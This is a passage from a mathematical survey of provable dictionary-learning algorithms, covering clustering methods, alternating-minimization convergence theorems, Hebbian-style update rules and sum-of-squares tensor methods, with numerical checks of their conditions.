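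The proof must also bound the probability that a new sample intersects all ℓ supports using only s < ℓ atoms. By the pigeonhole principle, one of those atoms must lie in two of the supports. Any two supports share at most a constant number of atoms, so there are few choices for that atom, and the probability is at most of order k^(2s−1)/m^s. No single atom lies in all ℓ supports, so s is at least 2, and the probability is well below k/m as long as k is well below √m.

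These larger tests are slow. The algorithm picks a sample and ℓ − 1 of its neighbours at random, and the neighbours all share the same atom with it only about once in k^(ℓ−2) attempts, so it has to try about k^(ℓ−2)m log² m groups. For m = 4,096, k = 50 and ℓ = 10, that is more than 10¹⁷. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) gives the running time as n^Θ(1/γ) for k up to n^(1/2−γ)/μ. This is polynomial for any fixed γ, but the exponent grows without limit as k approaches √n.

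### From a cluster to its atom

Every sample in the cluster of atom i equals xᵢaᵢ plus a random mixture of other atoms. Averaging the whole cluster would give roughly zero because the sign of xᵢ varies, so the algorithm first separates the samples by that sign. If two members of the cluster have no other atom in common, the sign of their inner product shows whether their xᵢ have the same sign. The algorithm can recognise such pairs because they appear together in no other cluster. Starting from one member, it labels the others directly or through an intermediate member. The proof shows that each member forms such a pair with at least two thirds of the cluster, so an intermediate always exists.

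Within one half, xᵢ always has the same sign and the other coefficients still average to zero, so the mean of its samples points along aᵢ. The other k − 1 atoms in each sample cause an error that shrinks like √(k/N) when N samples are averaged. The algorithm needs about m log m/ε² samples in total to bring this error below ε for every atom.

The alternative is to compute the top singular vector of the cluster, the direction in which its samples vary most. The variance is at least 1 along aᵢ and at most about k/m + μk/√n in directions perpendicular to it. This method does not need the signs, and it works even when the coefficients do not average to zero. But its error can be as large as the greater of μk/√n and √(k/m), even with more samples. K-SVD updates atoms the same way, but it chooses the samples using its current estimate of the dictionary, whereas here the clusters are already correct.

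Averaging alone requires 100 times as many samples for each extra digit of precision. So once every estimated atom is within 1/(100k) of the true one, Arora and colleagues switch to a refinement procedure. For each fresh sample, it selects the atoms whose estimates have an inner product with the sample above 1/2 in absolute value. At this accuracy, those atoms are exactly the sample's support. Least squares then gives the coefficients. To update atom j, the procedure takes each sample where xⱼ is positive, subtracts the estimated contributions of the other atoms, and averages the results.

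In a plain average, the other atoms contribute noise of a fixed size. After the subtraction, only the error in their estimates remains, so the noise shrinks as the estimates improve. Each round uses about m log² m samples and reduces the column-wise error by a constant factor. Reaching error ε therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε), so the total number of samples grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². This gain requires noiseless data, because when each sample contains independent noise, even a dictionary with a single atom needs on the order of 1/ε² samples.

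### The main theorem

With the three-sample test, the theorem covers every μ-incoherent dictionary with

k ≤ c · min(m^(2/5), √n/(μ log n))

for some constant c. The algorithm needs no warm start and with high probability returns a dictionary within column-wise error ε. Up to a constant, the number of samples is

(m²/k²) log m + mk² log m + m log m log(1/ε).

The first term is the number of samples needed for clustering. With that many samples, every pair of atoms appears together about log m times, which lets the proof bound how much any two clusters overlap. The second term is the number needed for averaging to be accurate enough for refinement to start, and the third is the number needed for refinement.

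For n = 4,096, m = 65,536 and k = 5, the first term is 1.9 billion and the second is 18 million, but the constants can reverse that order. Putting the required accuracy of 1/(100k) into the averaging bound multiplies the second term by 10⁴, to about 180 billion. The sparsity condition is even more restrictive, allowing only one atom per sample even if c = 1, because a random dictionary of this size has μ of about 6.7 and √n/(μ log n) is therefore 1.15. The table above suggests that the connection graph remains mostly accurate up to about k = 8. The proof's limit is much lower because it assumes that every pair of atoms overlaps as much as the worst pair.

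For larger groups, m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)) replaces m^(2/5) in the sparsity limit, and c depends on ℓ. Arora and colleagues give a sample count of (m/k)^(ℓ−1) log m + mk² log m log(1/ε) in their main theorem, but (m²/k²) log m + k^(ℓ−2)m log² m in their detailed theorem on clustering.

The theorem also covers independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, but then requires σ²/ε² times as many samples. As printed, it allows any σ that grows more slowly than √n, which seems too wide a range for a fixed threshold of 1/2. If σ is the standard deviation in each coordinate, the noise in two samples has an inner product of about σ²√n. This equals the signal from a shared atom, which is 1, when σ = n^(−1/4), or 0.125 for n = 4,096.

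Building the graph from 1.9 billion samples takes around 10²² operations. Arora and colleagues suggest a faster heuristic that finds approximate clusters with a truncated power method, an iterative search for a sparse leading eigenvector of the graph. In their experiments, starting K-SVD from these clusters made it converge faster and succeed more often. Arora, Ge and colleagues later produced a starting dictionary with a different method, which needs only about mk samples.

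### Correlated atoms and less regular coefficients

None of this requires atoms to appear independently. For the ℓ-sample test, the theorem requires bounded joint moments, meaning that for any set of ℓ atoms, the probability that a sample uses all of them is at most c^ℓ times the product of their individual probabilities, where c does not grow with the size of the problem. A uniformly random choice of k atoms satisfies this for every fixed ℓ, as do many distributions in which certain atoms tend to appear together. For overcomplete dictionaries, methods based on independent component analysis, which separate a signal into statistically independent sources, require the stronger condition that every four atoms appear independently.

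The condition limits how often two atoms can appear together. With m = 65,536 and k = 5, a typical atom appears in one sample in 13,000, and two independent atoms appear together in one sample in 170 million. Bounded moments would let the pair appear together, say, 100 times as often. But if one atom appeared only with the other, they would appear together 13,000 times as often as independent atoms. This violates the condition because that factor, m/k, grows with the dictionary.

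When only three-way moments are bounded, a few pairs of samples may share many atoms. Such pairs have many common neighbours that need not all share a single atom, so unrelated samples can end up in a cluster. Arora and colleagues remove the unrelated samples with a second pass, which keeps a sample only if it has enough neighbours within the cluster.

The main theorem assumes more about the coefficients' values than about their supports. Given the support, the nonzero values must be independent, have mean zero, and lie between 1 and a constant C in absolute value. This excludes data in which every coefficient is positive.

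A second theorem drops the requirements of independence and zero mean. It also lets pairs of atoms appear together up to n^τ times as often as chance predicts, for a small τ, and triples up to nearly n^(1/4) times as often. Without random signs there may be no cancellation in the inner product of two samples, and the k² unwanted terms can add up to k²μ/√n. Keeping this below 1/2 requires k to be at most about n^(1/4)/√μ. The full condition is

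k ≤ c · min(m^(1/4), n^(1/4−τ/2)/√μ).

The algorithm then estimates each atom from the top singular vector of its cluster, with an error of order k√μ/n^(1/4−τ/2) regardless of the number of samples. For the random dictionary with n = 4,096 and k = 2, this is already about 0.65 when τ = 0, ignoring constants. Arora and colleagues only sketch the proof, and they present the theorem to illustrate what the approach can handle, without trying to optimise the trade-off. They also outline a version for coefficients that are sometimes close to zero. It finds most of the samples in each cluster and still produces a dictionary accurate enough for sparse recovery.

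### A clustering method with fewer samples

*A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) presents a similar algorithm, developed independently. This algorithm also connects samples with large inner products. It needs only about m log m samples for approximate recovery, but it requires sparser codes and uniformly random supports.

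For each connected pair of samples, called anchors, the algorithm collects their common neighbours. If the anchors share exactly one atom, nearly all of these neighbours use it too, and so are connected to one another. If the anchors share several atoms, some neighbours use one of those atoms and some use another, so many pairs of neighbours have no atom in common. The algorithm splits the neighbours into random pairs and accepts the group if more than 61/64 of the pairs are connected. The expected fraction is at least 1 − 24k³/m when the anchors share exactly one atom, which is 63/64 or more if k³ ≤ m/1536, and at most 60/64 when they share several. The top singular vector of each accepted group becomes the estimate of an atom.

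A group built from two anchors is less pure than one built from three samples. The probability that a new sample shares a different atom with each anchor is about (k²/m)², which is small compared with k/m only if k is well below m^(1/3). The exponent 1/3 is (ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1) with ℓ = 2. Two other limits on k are tighter. Agarwal and colleagues bound the unwanted terms by k²μ/√n, which restricts k to order n^(1/4), and the error of the singular vector tends to zero only if k is also well below m^(1/4).

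For coefficients of ±1, the theorem bounds the squared column-wise error by

32k(μ₁/√(nk) + μ₁²/n + k³/m + α² + α/√k),

where μ₁ is a bound on the largest singular value of A divided by √(m/n), and the number of samples is proportional to m/(α²k), up to a logarithm. More data reduces α but not the first three terms. The theorem also requires the bound to be below 1/4. For a random dictionary with n = 4,096 and m = 65,536, μ₁ is about 1.25, and the bound is 0.64 at k = 1 even with unlimited data. Despite its good scaling, the theorem therefore does not apply to any k at this size.

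When all nonzero coefficients are ±1, Agarwal and colleagues can go from an approximate dictionary to the exact one in a single round. They use the lasso, a regression method that favours small ℓ1 norms, to estimate each sample's code from the approximate dictionary. If every atom is within 1/(20k) of the true atom, each estimated coefficient is off by at most 9/20, so rounding to −1, 0 or 1 gives the exact code. Least squares on the exact codes then gives the exact dictionary. Later work repeats the code estimation and least squares steps as a form of alternating minimization, starting from the clustering output.

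The accuracy needed for this step limits k to order n^(1/5) and m^(1/6). One condition is m ≥ 38,400k⁶, so k = 2 requires about 2.5 million atoms. Agarwal and colleagues state that order m log m samples are still enough, but this holds only for fixed k, because their assumptions require α to be at most about 1/(38,400k^(5/2)), and the number of samples then grows like mk⁴.

### Clustering without the graph

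Both methods compare every pair of samples. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (Christie, Moscoso and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the samples with one direction at a time. The algorithm starts from a random direction, selects the p/m samples most correlated with it, and takes their normalized average as the next direction. If the first direction leans slightly towards one atom, samples using that atom are overrepresented in the selection, so the average leans towards it more strongly. Christie and colleagues proved that, with high probability, three rounds are enough to isolate an atom. About m log m random starts then find all the atoms, as in the coupon collector problem.

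So far the proof covers only coefficients equal to 0 or 1 and dictionaries with perpendicular atoms, which excludes the overcomplete case. It also assumes that the data contain every possible support exactly once, which means about 75 million samples for 100 atoms and k = 5. In simulations, the algorithm converged just as quickly with partial data and with atoms that were not perpendicular.

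## Alternating minimization from a good starting dictionary

Clustering produces an approximate dictionary, which methods such as MOD or K-SVD can refine. Whether they move towards the true atoms depends on how close the starting dictionary is to the true one. The starting dictionaries from which an algorithm converges to the true one form its basin of attraction. Two analyses, from 2014 and 2015, proved that alternating methods have a basin of attraction for overcomplete dictionaries, but gave very different bounds on its size.

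### ℓ1 decoding and least squares

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, analysed a version of MOD. Write B for the current estimate of the dictionary and εₜ for the error allowed in round t. Each round has three steps:

1. For every sample y, find the x with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those with ‖y − Bx‖ ≤ εₜ.
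2. Set to zero every entry of x whose magnitude is at most 9kεₜ.
3. Replace B with the least-squares dictionary for these codes and rescale its columns to length one.

The theorem has these conditions:

- A satisfies the RIP with δ₂ₖ < 0.1.
- The largest singular value of A, written ‖A‖, is below μ₁√(m/n) for a constant μ₁. Unit columns already force it to be at least √(m/n), so μ₁ is greater than 1.
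- k is below a constant times n^(1/6)/μ₁^(1/3).
- Each support is a uniformly random set of k atoms, and the nonzero coefficients are independent, with mean square 1 and magnitude at most M.
- The number of samples is at least a constant times max(m², mM²k) log(m/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability.
- The starting dictionary has column-wise error below 1/(2592k²).

The column-wise error after t rounds is then at most √2 εₜ, where ε₀ = 1/(2592k²) and

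εₜ₊₁ = (25050 μ₁k³/√n) εₜ.

The sparsity condition keeps the factor in brackets below 1/2, so the error at least halves in each round. The algorithm uses the same samples throughout, so extra precision requires more rounds but no more data. The theorem also does not assume incoherence. It allows coefficients arbitrarily close to zero because the cutoff in step 2 shrinks along with the error.

The contraction factor comes from one identity. Let X̂ be the estimated codes, X̂⁺ their pseudo-inverse and Δ = X − X̂. Least squares gives B = YX̂⁺ = AXX̂⁺, and X̂X̂⁺ is the identity, so

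B − A = AΔX̂⁺.

The diagonal entries of ΔX̂⁺ only rescale each atom, which step 3 undoes, but the off-diagonal entries mix in other atoms. Agarwal and colleagues used the RIP to show that every coefficient is off by at most 9kεₜ. They then proved that the off-diagonal part of any column of ΔX̂⁺ has length at most 1968k²/√m times this bound. Multiplying by A increases that length by a factor of at most μ₁√(m/n), so the other atoms contribute an error of at most 17712 μ₁k³εₜ/√n. The new atom has length at least 3/4 before rescaling, and dividing by 3/4 raises the constant to 23616, just under the printed 25050.

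With these constants, the theorem applies only when the dimension is enormous. Even for k = 1, the factor is below 1/2 only if n exceeds 2.5 billion. The starting dictionary must also be extremely accurate, with every atom within 0.000015 of the true one at k = 5.

The algorithm does much better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. Agarwal and colleagues tested it with n = 100, m = 200, k = 3 and about 8,000 samples. Their clustering method produced a starting dictionary with an error of 0.56, measured as the sine of the largest angle between an atom and its estimate, and five rounds of alternation reduced this to 10⁻⁶. The theorem would have required a starting error about 13,000 times smaller. In another experiment, they varied the number of samples p, and the success rate at a given p/m was nearly the same for several values of m, which suggests that order m samples are enough.

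Computing the starting dictionary makes the sparsity limit stricter. The bound on the squared error of their clustering method contains terms of order √(k/n) and k⁴/m. For the error to be 1/k², both terms must be below 1/k⁴, so k can be at most of order the smaller of n^(1/9) and m^(1/8). At n = 4,096, ignoring constants, this lowers the limit on k from n^(1/6) = 4 to n^(1/9) ≈ 2.5. The 2014 overlapping-clustering algorithm gives a better start, with error of order k/√m. This is below 1/k² for k up to m^(1/6), so the local theorem's limit of n^(1/6) is the stricter one. Both initializers need incoherent atoms and coefficients bounded away from zero, so the combined guarantees need them too, although the local theorem alone does not.

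### Descent on an unknown convex function

Arora and colleagues (2015) analysed alternating minimization as a form of gradient descent. If the learner knew the true codes X, it could minimize ‖Y − BX‖² over B, a convex function whose only minimum is at A. With only estimated codes, the learner cannot compute this function's gradient, but a step can still make progress if it points roughly towards A.

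To make this precise for one atom, let a be the true atom, b the current estimate and b − ηg the next one. The direction g is (α, β, ε)-correlated with a if

⟨g, b − a⟩ ≥ α‖b − a‖² + β‖g‖² − ε.

The α term requires more progress when b is further from a. The β term prevents overshooting by requiring a long step to point closely toward a. The bias, ε, is the amount by which the direction may fall short of these requirements. The gradient of a smooth, strongly convex function satisfies the condition with ε = 0.

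Geometric convergence follows by expanding a square:

‖b − ηg − a‖² = ‖b − a‖² − 2η⟨g, b − a⟩ + η²‖g‖²
≤ (1 − 2αη)‖b − a‖² − η(2β − η)‖g‖² + 2ηε
≤ (1 − 2αη)‖b − a‖² + 2ηε.

The last line holds whenever 0 < η ≤ 2β. After s steps from b₀, the squared error is at most (1 − 2αη)ˢ‖b₀ − a‖² + ε/α. It therefore shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by the bias.

The condition concerns only the direction of the step, so the codes can come from any decoding rule, including ones easier to analyse than basis pursuit.

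### A rule that neurons could carry out

Arora and colleagues chose a much simpler decoder. Suppose every nonzero coefficient has magnitude at least C. Each round takes fresh samples and computes

x = threshold(Bᵀy),
B ← B + η × average of (y − Bx) sgn(x)ᵀ.

The threshold keeps entries of magnitude at least C/2 and sets the rest to zero, and sgn replaces each entry with its sign. (The paper prints a minus sign in the update, which would move B away from A.)

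For example, suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each sample is plus or minus one of them, and the current estimates are b₁ = (0.96, 0.28) and b₂ = (0, 1). The sample (0, 1) gives Bᵀy = (0.28, 1). A threshold of 0.5 removes the false 0.28, so the residual y − Bx is zero. The sample (1, 0) gives Bᵀy = (0.96, 0) and the residual (0.08, −0.27). If half the samples use each atom and η = m/k = 2, one round moves b₁ to (1.04, 0.01) and leaves b₂ unchanged.

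A small neural network can carry out this rule. One layer of neurons holds y, a second computes the residual and a third holds x, with B stored in the connections between the second and third. Each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins, which neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. The sign function makes the rule only approximately Hebbian, but it simplifies the proof.

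The decoder also has the same form as a one-layer SAE encoder with W_enc equal to the transpose of W_dec. The analysis therefore gives conditions under which such an encoder finds the correct support. It does not cover autoencoder training, in which gradients also pass through the encoder.

To see why one layer can be enough, write entry i of Bᵀy as

⟨bᵢ, y⟩ = ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩xᵢ + Σ ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩xⱼ, summed over the other atoms j in the sample.

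The first term is close to xᵢ, so it is either zero or at least nearly C in magnitude. The sum is interference from the other atoms, which mostly cancels because their coefficients have mean zero. Its variance is of order μ²k/n plus the squared error of bᵢ. If this variance is below a small constant divided by log m, all m entries land on the correct side of the threshold with high probability. Incoherence and sparsity control the first part of the variance, and the warm start controls the second.

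The signs of the code are then correct, but its values still contain interference. When a sample uses atom i, the decoder adds ⟨bⱼ, aᵢ⟩xᵢ to the coefficient of every other atom j in the sample. The residual therefore loses a little of aᵢ along each bⱼ. This loss always has the same sign relative to xᵢ, so it does not average out across samples. Arora and colleagues proved that the expected step moves bᵢ towards aᵢ with an error of order k/n. This satisfies the correlation condition with α of order k/m, β of order m/k and ε of order k³/(mn²). The error floor √(ε/α) is therefore of order k/n, even with unlimited data.

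The theorem requires k to be at most a small constant times √n/(μ log n), and the initial column-wise error to be at most a small constant times 1/log n. The starting dictionary B must also satisfy ‖B − A‖ ≤ 2‖A‖, which prevents the errors of many atoms from lining up in one direction. A must be μ-incoherent with ‖A‖ of order √(m/n), and m may exceed n only by a constant factor unless k is smaller. Each round uses about mk fresh samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The expected squared error then shrinks geometrically until the column-wise error is of order √(k/n), where sampling noise outweighs the k/n bias.

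For n = 4,096, m = 65,536 and k = 5, the rule needs a starting dictionary within 0.12 of the true one and ends with an error of about 0.035. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs 330,000 samples per round, while the 2014 theorem requires 4.3 billion samples. The 2014 theorem also requires a much closer start, because ordinary ℓ1 decoding is very sensitive to errors in the dictionary, whereas thresholding only has to get the signs right.

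### Removing the bias

The bias comes from overlaps between aᵢ and the other estimated atoms. Arora and colleagues remove most of it by using a different decoding matrix for each atom. To update atom i, they keep bᵢ and replace every other bⱼ with its component perpendicular to bᵢ:

bⱼ − ⟨bⱼ, b̄ᵢ⟩b̄ᵢ, where b̄ᵢ is bᵢ scaled to length one.

These new vectors are perpendicular to bᵢ, so they overlap with aᵢ only to the extent that aᵢ differs from bᵢ. The interference therefore shrinks as the estimate improves. From the same warm start, the column-wise error falls geometrically until it is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. The number of samples is polynomial, but the paper does not specify the exponent.

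Arora and colleagues also analysed a rule closer to Olshausen and Field's original, with x in place of sgn(x). It converges too, but the proof involves quadratic error terms and requires projecting B onto a convex set after each step. The proof bounds the combined error (the square root of the summed squared errors over all atoms) by order k√m/n.

### A start from pairs of samples

The 2015 paper also supplies a way to find the warm start. It picks two samples, u and v, and uses them to reweight p₂ others:

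M = (1/p₂) Σ ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩ yyᵀ.

Suppose u and v share only atom i. If a fresh sample y also uses atom i, its inner products with u and v both contain a multiple of xᵢ. Their product contains xᵢ², so these contributions have the same sign in every such sample and add up. When y does not use atom i, the two inner products usually have unrelated signs, and the contributions mostly cancel. M is therefore close to a multiple of aᵢaᵢᵀ, and its top singular vector is within order 1/log n of aᵢ or −aᵢ.

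The singular values also show whether u and v share exactly one atom. If they share none, the largest singular value is well below k/m. If they share several, the second-largest is also of order k/m. The algorithm therefore accepts a pair only when the largest is of order k/m and the second-largest is smaller by a factor of about log m. It skips any vector close to one it already has and continues until it has found m atoms. A final projection enforces the condition on ‖B − A‖.

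Clustering needs most individual edges to be correct, whereas this method uses the inner products as weights, so errors average out over many samples. About mk samples are enough, and the learner does not need to know m in advance. The computation is still heavy because finding a suitable pair for every atom takes on the order of m²/k² pairs, each with its own n × n matrix. For m = 65,536 and k = 5, that is about 170 million pairs before logarithmic factors.

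The paper's introduction gives the same sparsity limit, √n/(μ log n), for the whole procedure as for the update rule. The detailed theorem for the initializer replaces log n with log³ n, which lowers the limit by a factor of about 70 at n = 4,096.

### Relaxing the conditions

Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *NOODL*, removed the bias by decoding in several steps. Their algorithm starts from the same thresholded Bᵀy and then repeats

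x ← threshold(x − ηₓBᵀ(Bx − y)).

Each repetition subtracts some of the interference left by the previous one. After about log n repetitions, the remaining error in the code depends only on the error in the dictionary, so the code and dictionary both converge geometrically to their true values. The sparsity limit and warm start are the same as in the 2015 theorem, but each round needs about mk² samples instead of mk.

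In tests with n = 1,000 and m = 1,500, Rambhatla and colleagues found that both 2015 rules stopped improving while their error was still substantial for k of 10, 20 and 50, while their own algorithm, NOODL, kept improving. The corrected 2015 rule should have almost no bias, but each round used only 5,000 samples, fewer than mk, so the test does not contradict the rule's theorem. NOODL also converged at k = 100, about three times √n.

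Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, relaxed the condition on ‖A‖ to a bound of C_b/k on the largest entry of A, where C_b = 1/(2000M²). This lets m be any fixed power of n. They decoded with a variant of ℓ1 minimization designed for dictionaries that contain errors, and allowed k up to order √n when μ is constant. Every entry of the starting dictionary must be within C_b/(2k) of its true value, and the largest entrywise error then shrinks by a factor of 7/8 per round.

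This radius allows large column-wise errors, because small errors in every entry can add up to 1/2 or more. But the constants again restrict k severely. A unit-length column has an entry of magnitude at least 1/√n, so the bound on the entries implies k ≤ C_b√n, and even k = 2 requires n to be at least 16 million. The conference version also claimed convergence from a random start, but Chatterji and Bartlett withdrew that claim in a 2019 erratum and added the warm start as an assumption.

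The √n limit on k can also be relaxed. Arora and colleagues had shown that if supports are uniformly random, thresholding still finds the correct signs for k up to order n/log n, because a random support rarely contains many atoms that overlap with the same atom. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, proved that MOD and online dictionary learning, a close relative of K-SVD, converge with this kind of decoding. Their theorem allows k of order n/log m when atoms are equally common and A spreads evenly over all directions. It requires only that coherence be below order 1/log m, and the basin has radius of order 1/log m.

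Ruetz and Schnass's theorem also allows some atoms to be much more common than others, which they believe no earlier recovery theorem did. The number of samples needed per round grows with the inverse cube of the rarest atom's frequency, although they expect that a better proof would reduce this. Accuracy is limited because at this density a few supports contain nearly dependent atoms, and no decoder can recover the codes on those supports.

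They give explicit upper limits for their main constants. With m = 65,536, k = 5 and coefficients of equal magnitude, those limits put the radius of the basin at about 0.0006, roughly 36 times the radius in the 2014 theorem. The same limits also require coherence below 0.00014. The Welch bound at n = 4,096 is about 100 times larger, so with these constants the theorem doesn't cover any dictionary of that size.

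| Result | Largest k, up to constants | Required start | Samples, up to logarithms | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | n^(1/6) | 1/(2592k²) | m² in total | any ε |
| Arora and colleagues, simple rule | √n/(μ log n) | order 1/log n | mk per round | √(k/n) |
| Arora and colleagues, corrected rule | √n/(μ log n) | order 1/log n | polynomial | below any power of 1/n |
| Rambhatla and colleagues | √n/(μ log n) | order 1/log n | mk² per round | any ε |
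| Chatterji and Bartlett | √n for constant μ | 1/(4000M²k) in each entry | m/(kR²) per round, for entrywise error R | any ε |
| Ruetz and Schnass | n/log m | order 1/log m | at least (m/k)³/ε² per round | ε, down to a limit set by A |

### Starting outside the proven basin

The proved convergence radius has barely changed since 2015. *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (2022) still describes a column-wise error of 1/log n as the best known. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says only that such algorithms converge "at least locally".

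The true basins of attraction are clearly larger than the proved ones. Rambhatla and colleagues saw convergence from outside their prescribed region, with the error shrinking geometrically once the estimate was close enough. Ruetz and Schnass proved convergence from starting errors approaching √2, the largest possible, if every estimated atom overlaps much more with its own true atom than with any other. A random dictionary is unlikely to meet this condition, because two estimates often overlap most with the same true atom. Ruetz and Schnass also describe how to construct incoherent starting dictionaries from which both of their algorithms converge to a wrong answer, so no theorem can guarantee recovery from every reasonable-looking start.

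In experiments by Christie and colleagues, standard MOD usually failed from a random start. A greedy version, which updates the dictionary after a single decoding step instead of running the decoder to convergence, did much better. The decoding step multiplies y by a scaled Bᵀ and applies a soft threshold, so it is again a one-layer encoder. One run recovered most of the atoms, and a few restarts followed by clustering recovered all of them. Nobody has proved that the greedy version works. Christie and colleagues devised Iterative Atom Refinement as a simplified model of it. Their proof for Iterative Atom Refinement excludes overcomplete dictionaries, but in simulations the algorithm recovered all 300 atoms of random dictionaries in as few as 30 dimensions, where the coherence reached 0.70.

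## Sum-of-squares algorithms for denser coefficients

The clustering algorithm of Arora and colleagues fails when k is near √n, because the inner product of two samples no longer shows whether they share an atom. Some alternating methods work with more nonzeros, but they need a warm start, which clustering cannot provide for such data. In *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014) got past the √n limit by using averages over many samples. Their algorithm needs neither a warm start nor incoherence, and it allows k up to n^(1−δ) for any constant δ > 0. It runs in polynomial time, but the exponent is so large that the result is purely theoretical.

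### High moments peak at the atoms

For most unit vectors u, the inner products ⟨y, u⟩ across the samples y look like normally distributed noise. If u is an atom, they still look like noise except in the few samples that use the atom, where the atom's coefficient is added to the noise. These rare jumps barely affect the average of ⟨y, u⟩², but higher powers magnify them.

For example, take a random dictionary with n = 4,096 and m = 65,536, and let each sample have k = 200 nonzero coefficients of ±1, about three times √n. If the other atoms' contributions behave like Gaussian noise, the average of ⟨y, u⟩² is only 6% larger at an atom than in a random direction. The average fourth power is 1.6 times as large, the eighth 16 times, and the twelfth about 210 times.

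The algebra behind this is easiest to see for the fourth power. Let vᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, u⟩, so that ⟨y, u⟩ = Σ xᵢvᵢ, and write E for the average over samples. Then

E⟨y, u⟩⁴ = Σ E[xᵢ⁴] vᵢ⁴ + 3 Σ E[xᵢ²xⱼ²] vᵢ²vⱼ² + terms with odd powers,

where the second sum runs over ordered pairs of different atoms. Rescale the coefficients so that every E[xᵢ⁴] equals 1. If two given atoms rarely appear together, the second sum is small. If the coefficients have random signs, the terms with odd powers average to zero. The same expansion works for any even d, so E⟨y, u⟩^d is close to

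Σ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d.

The following table evaluates this sum for the dictionary a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Direction u | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| a₂ | 1.64 | 1.01 |
| a₃ | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| halfway between a₁ and a₃ | 1.80 | 0.21 |
| halfway between a₂ and a₃ | 1.90 | 0.70 |

At d = 2 the only peak is at a₃, and both halfway points score higher than a₁ and a₂. At d = 20 there is a separate peak near each atom.

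A short bound shows how large d has to be. Suppose ⟨aᵢ, u⟩² ≤ 1 − ε for every atom, so that u is not close to any of them. Then

Σ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d ≤ (1 − ε)^((d−2)/2) Σ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩² ≤ (1 − ε)^((d−2)/2) ‖A‖²,

where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the dictionary. At an atom the sum is at least 1, so the maximum must lie near an atom once d is well above (log ‖A‖²)/ε. For the random dictionary above, ‖A‖² is about 25. With ε = 0.1, which corresponds to a column-wise error of 0.32, the bound drops below 1 at d = 64.

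### Nice distributions

Barak and colleagues call the coefficient distribution (d, τ)-nice if, after rescaling, it satisfies three conditions:

- E[xᵢ^d] = 1 for every i.
- E[xᵢ^(d/2) xⱼ^(d/2)] ≤ τ for every pair of different atoms.
- Every non-square moment of degree d is zero. A moment is non-square if it contains a coefficient to an odd power, as E[x₁³x₂] and E[x₁²x₂x₃] do.

They also require E[xᵢ^(2d)] to be at most polynomial in n, so that extremely rare events do not dominate the averages.

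The parameter τ measures sparsity. For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients it is at most θ. If the nonzero coefficients are ±1 before rescaling, τ bounds the probability that a sample uses atom j given that it uses atom i. It therefore also limits how often two atoms can appear together, but less strictly than the clustering theorem, which allows this only a constant factor more often than chance predicts. Here two atoms may appear together in a small constant fraction of the samples that use either one.

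Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because no method can identify two atoms that always appear together with independent Gaussian coefficients. Rotating both atoms within the plane they span leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

The first condition requires all atoms to be about equally prominent. With ±1 coefficients, for example, no atom can be much rarer than another. Barak and colleagues can relax this condition, but finding the weaker atoms then requires incoherence.

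Independent random signs satisfy the third condition, whatever the supports are. Data without random signs may also satisfy it after subtracting pairs of samples. The difference y − y′ = A(x − x′) is again a combination of the same atoms, with about twice as many nonzero coefficients, and every coefficient is symmetric around zero. If the original coefficients were independent, all non-square moments then vanish. Subtraction does not remove correlations, however, so features whose strengths rise and fall together still violate the condition. Barak and colleagues allow non-square moments that are inverse-polynomially small, and they leave open whether the condition is necessary.

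### The reduction to tensor decomposition

The coefficients of Σ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d form a d-dimensional array, or tensor, with n^d entries. Recovering the vectors aᵢ from this array is called tensor decomposition. For d = 2 the array is the matrix AAᵀ, which many dictionaries share. For d ≥ 3 the decomposition is often unique even when there are more atoms than dimensions.

To get from samples to a tensor, the learner computes

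P(u) = the average of ⟨y, u⟩^d over the samples.

With unlimited data, P would still differ from the ideal polynomial because of the mixed moments. Barak and colleagues proved that for nice distributions

Σ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d ≤ E⟨y, u⟩^d ≤ Σ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d + τ d^d ‖A‖^(2d)

for every unit vector u. If the coefficients were independent, the learner could correct for the mixed moments, and the remaining error would shrink with more data. This is the easier problem of independent component analysis. With unknown correlations the error stays, so the decomposition algorithm has to tolerate an error of constant size.

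The factor d^d forces the "small constant" τ to be extremely small. At d = 64, d^d is about 10¹¹⁶, so the bound is useful only for τ below 10⁻¹¹⁶. With 65,536 atoms and random supports, even samples with two atoms have τ = 1/65,535. The bound is very loose. In the example with k = 200 and d = 12, the mixed moments add about 9 to the value of P at an atom, while the bound allows for 10²⁷.

### Pseudo-distributions

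The maximizers of P on the unit sphere lie near atoms, but maximizing such a polynomial is NP-hard in general. Local search is also unreliable because, in a typical direction, the ideal polynomial is of order m/n^(d/2), far smaller than the constant error, so the error can create false local maxima over most of the sphere. Barak and colleagues thought local search was unlikely to work here, although one can optimize a fourth-moment objective directly under stronger assumptions.

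The sum-of-squares method searches for a probability distribution over unit vectors instead of a single vector. A distribution that maximizes the average of P puts all its weight on maximizers of P, so the two problems have the same solutions. This helps because the average of P is linear in the distribution's moments, such as the averages of u₁u₂ and u₁²u₃². The remaining difficulty is determining which lists of numbers are the moments of an actual distribution.

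The method enforces only conditions that a computer can check efficiently. A pseudo-expectation of degree ℓ is a linear rule Ẽ that assigns a number to every polynomial in u of degree at most ℓ, with

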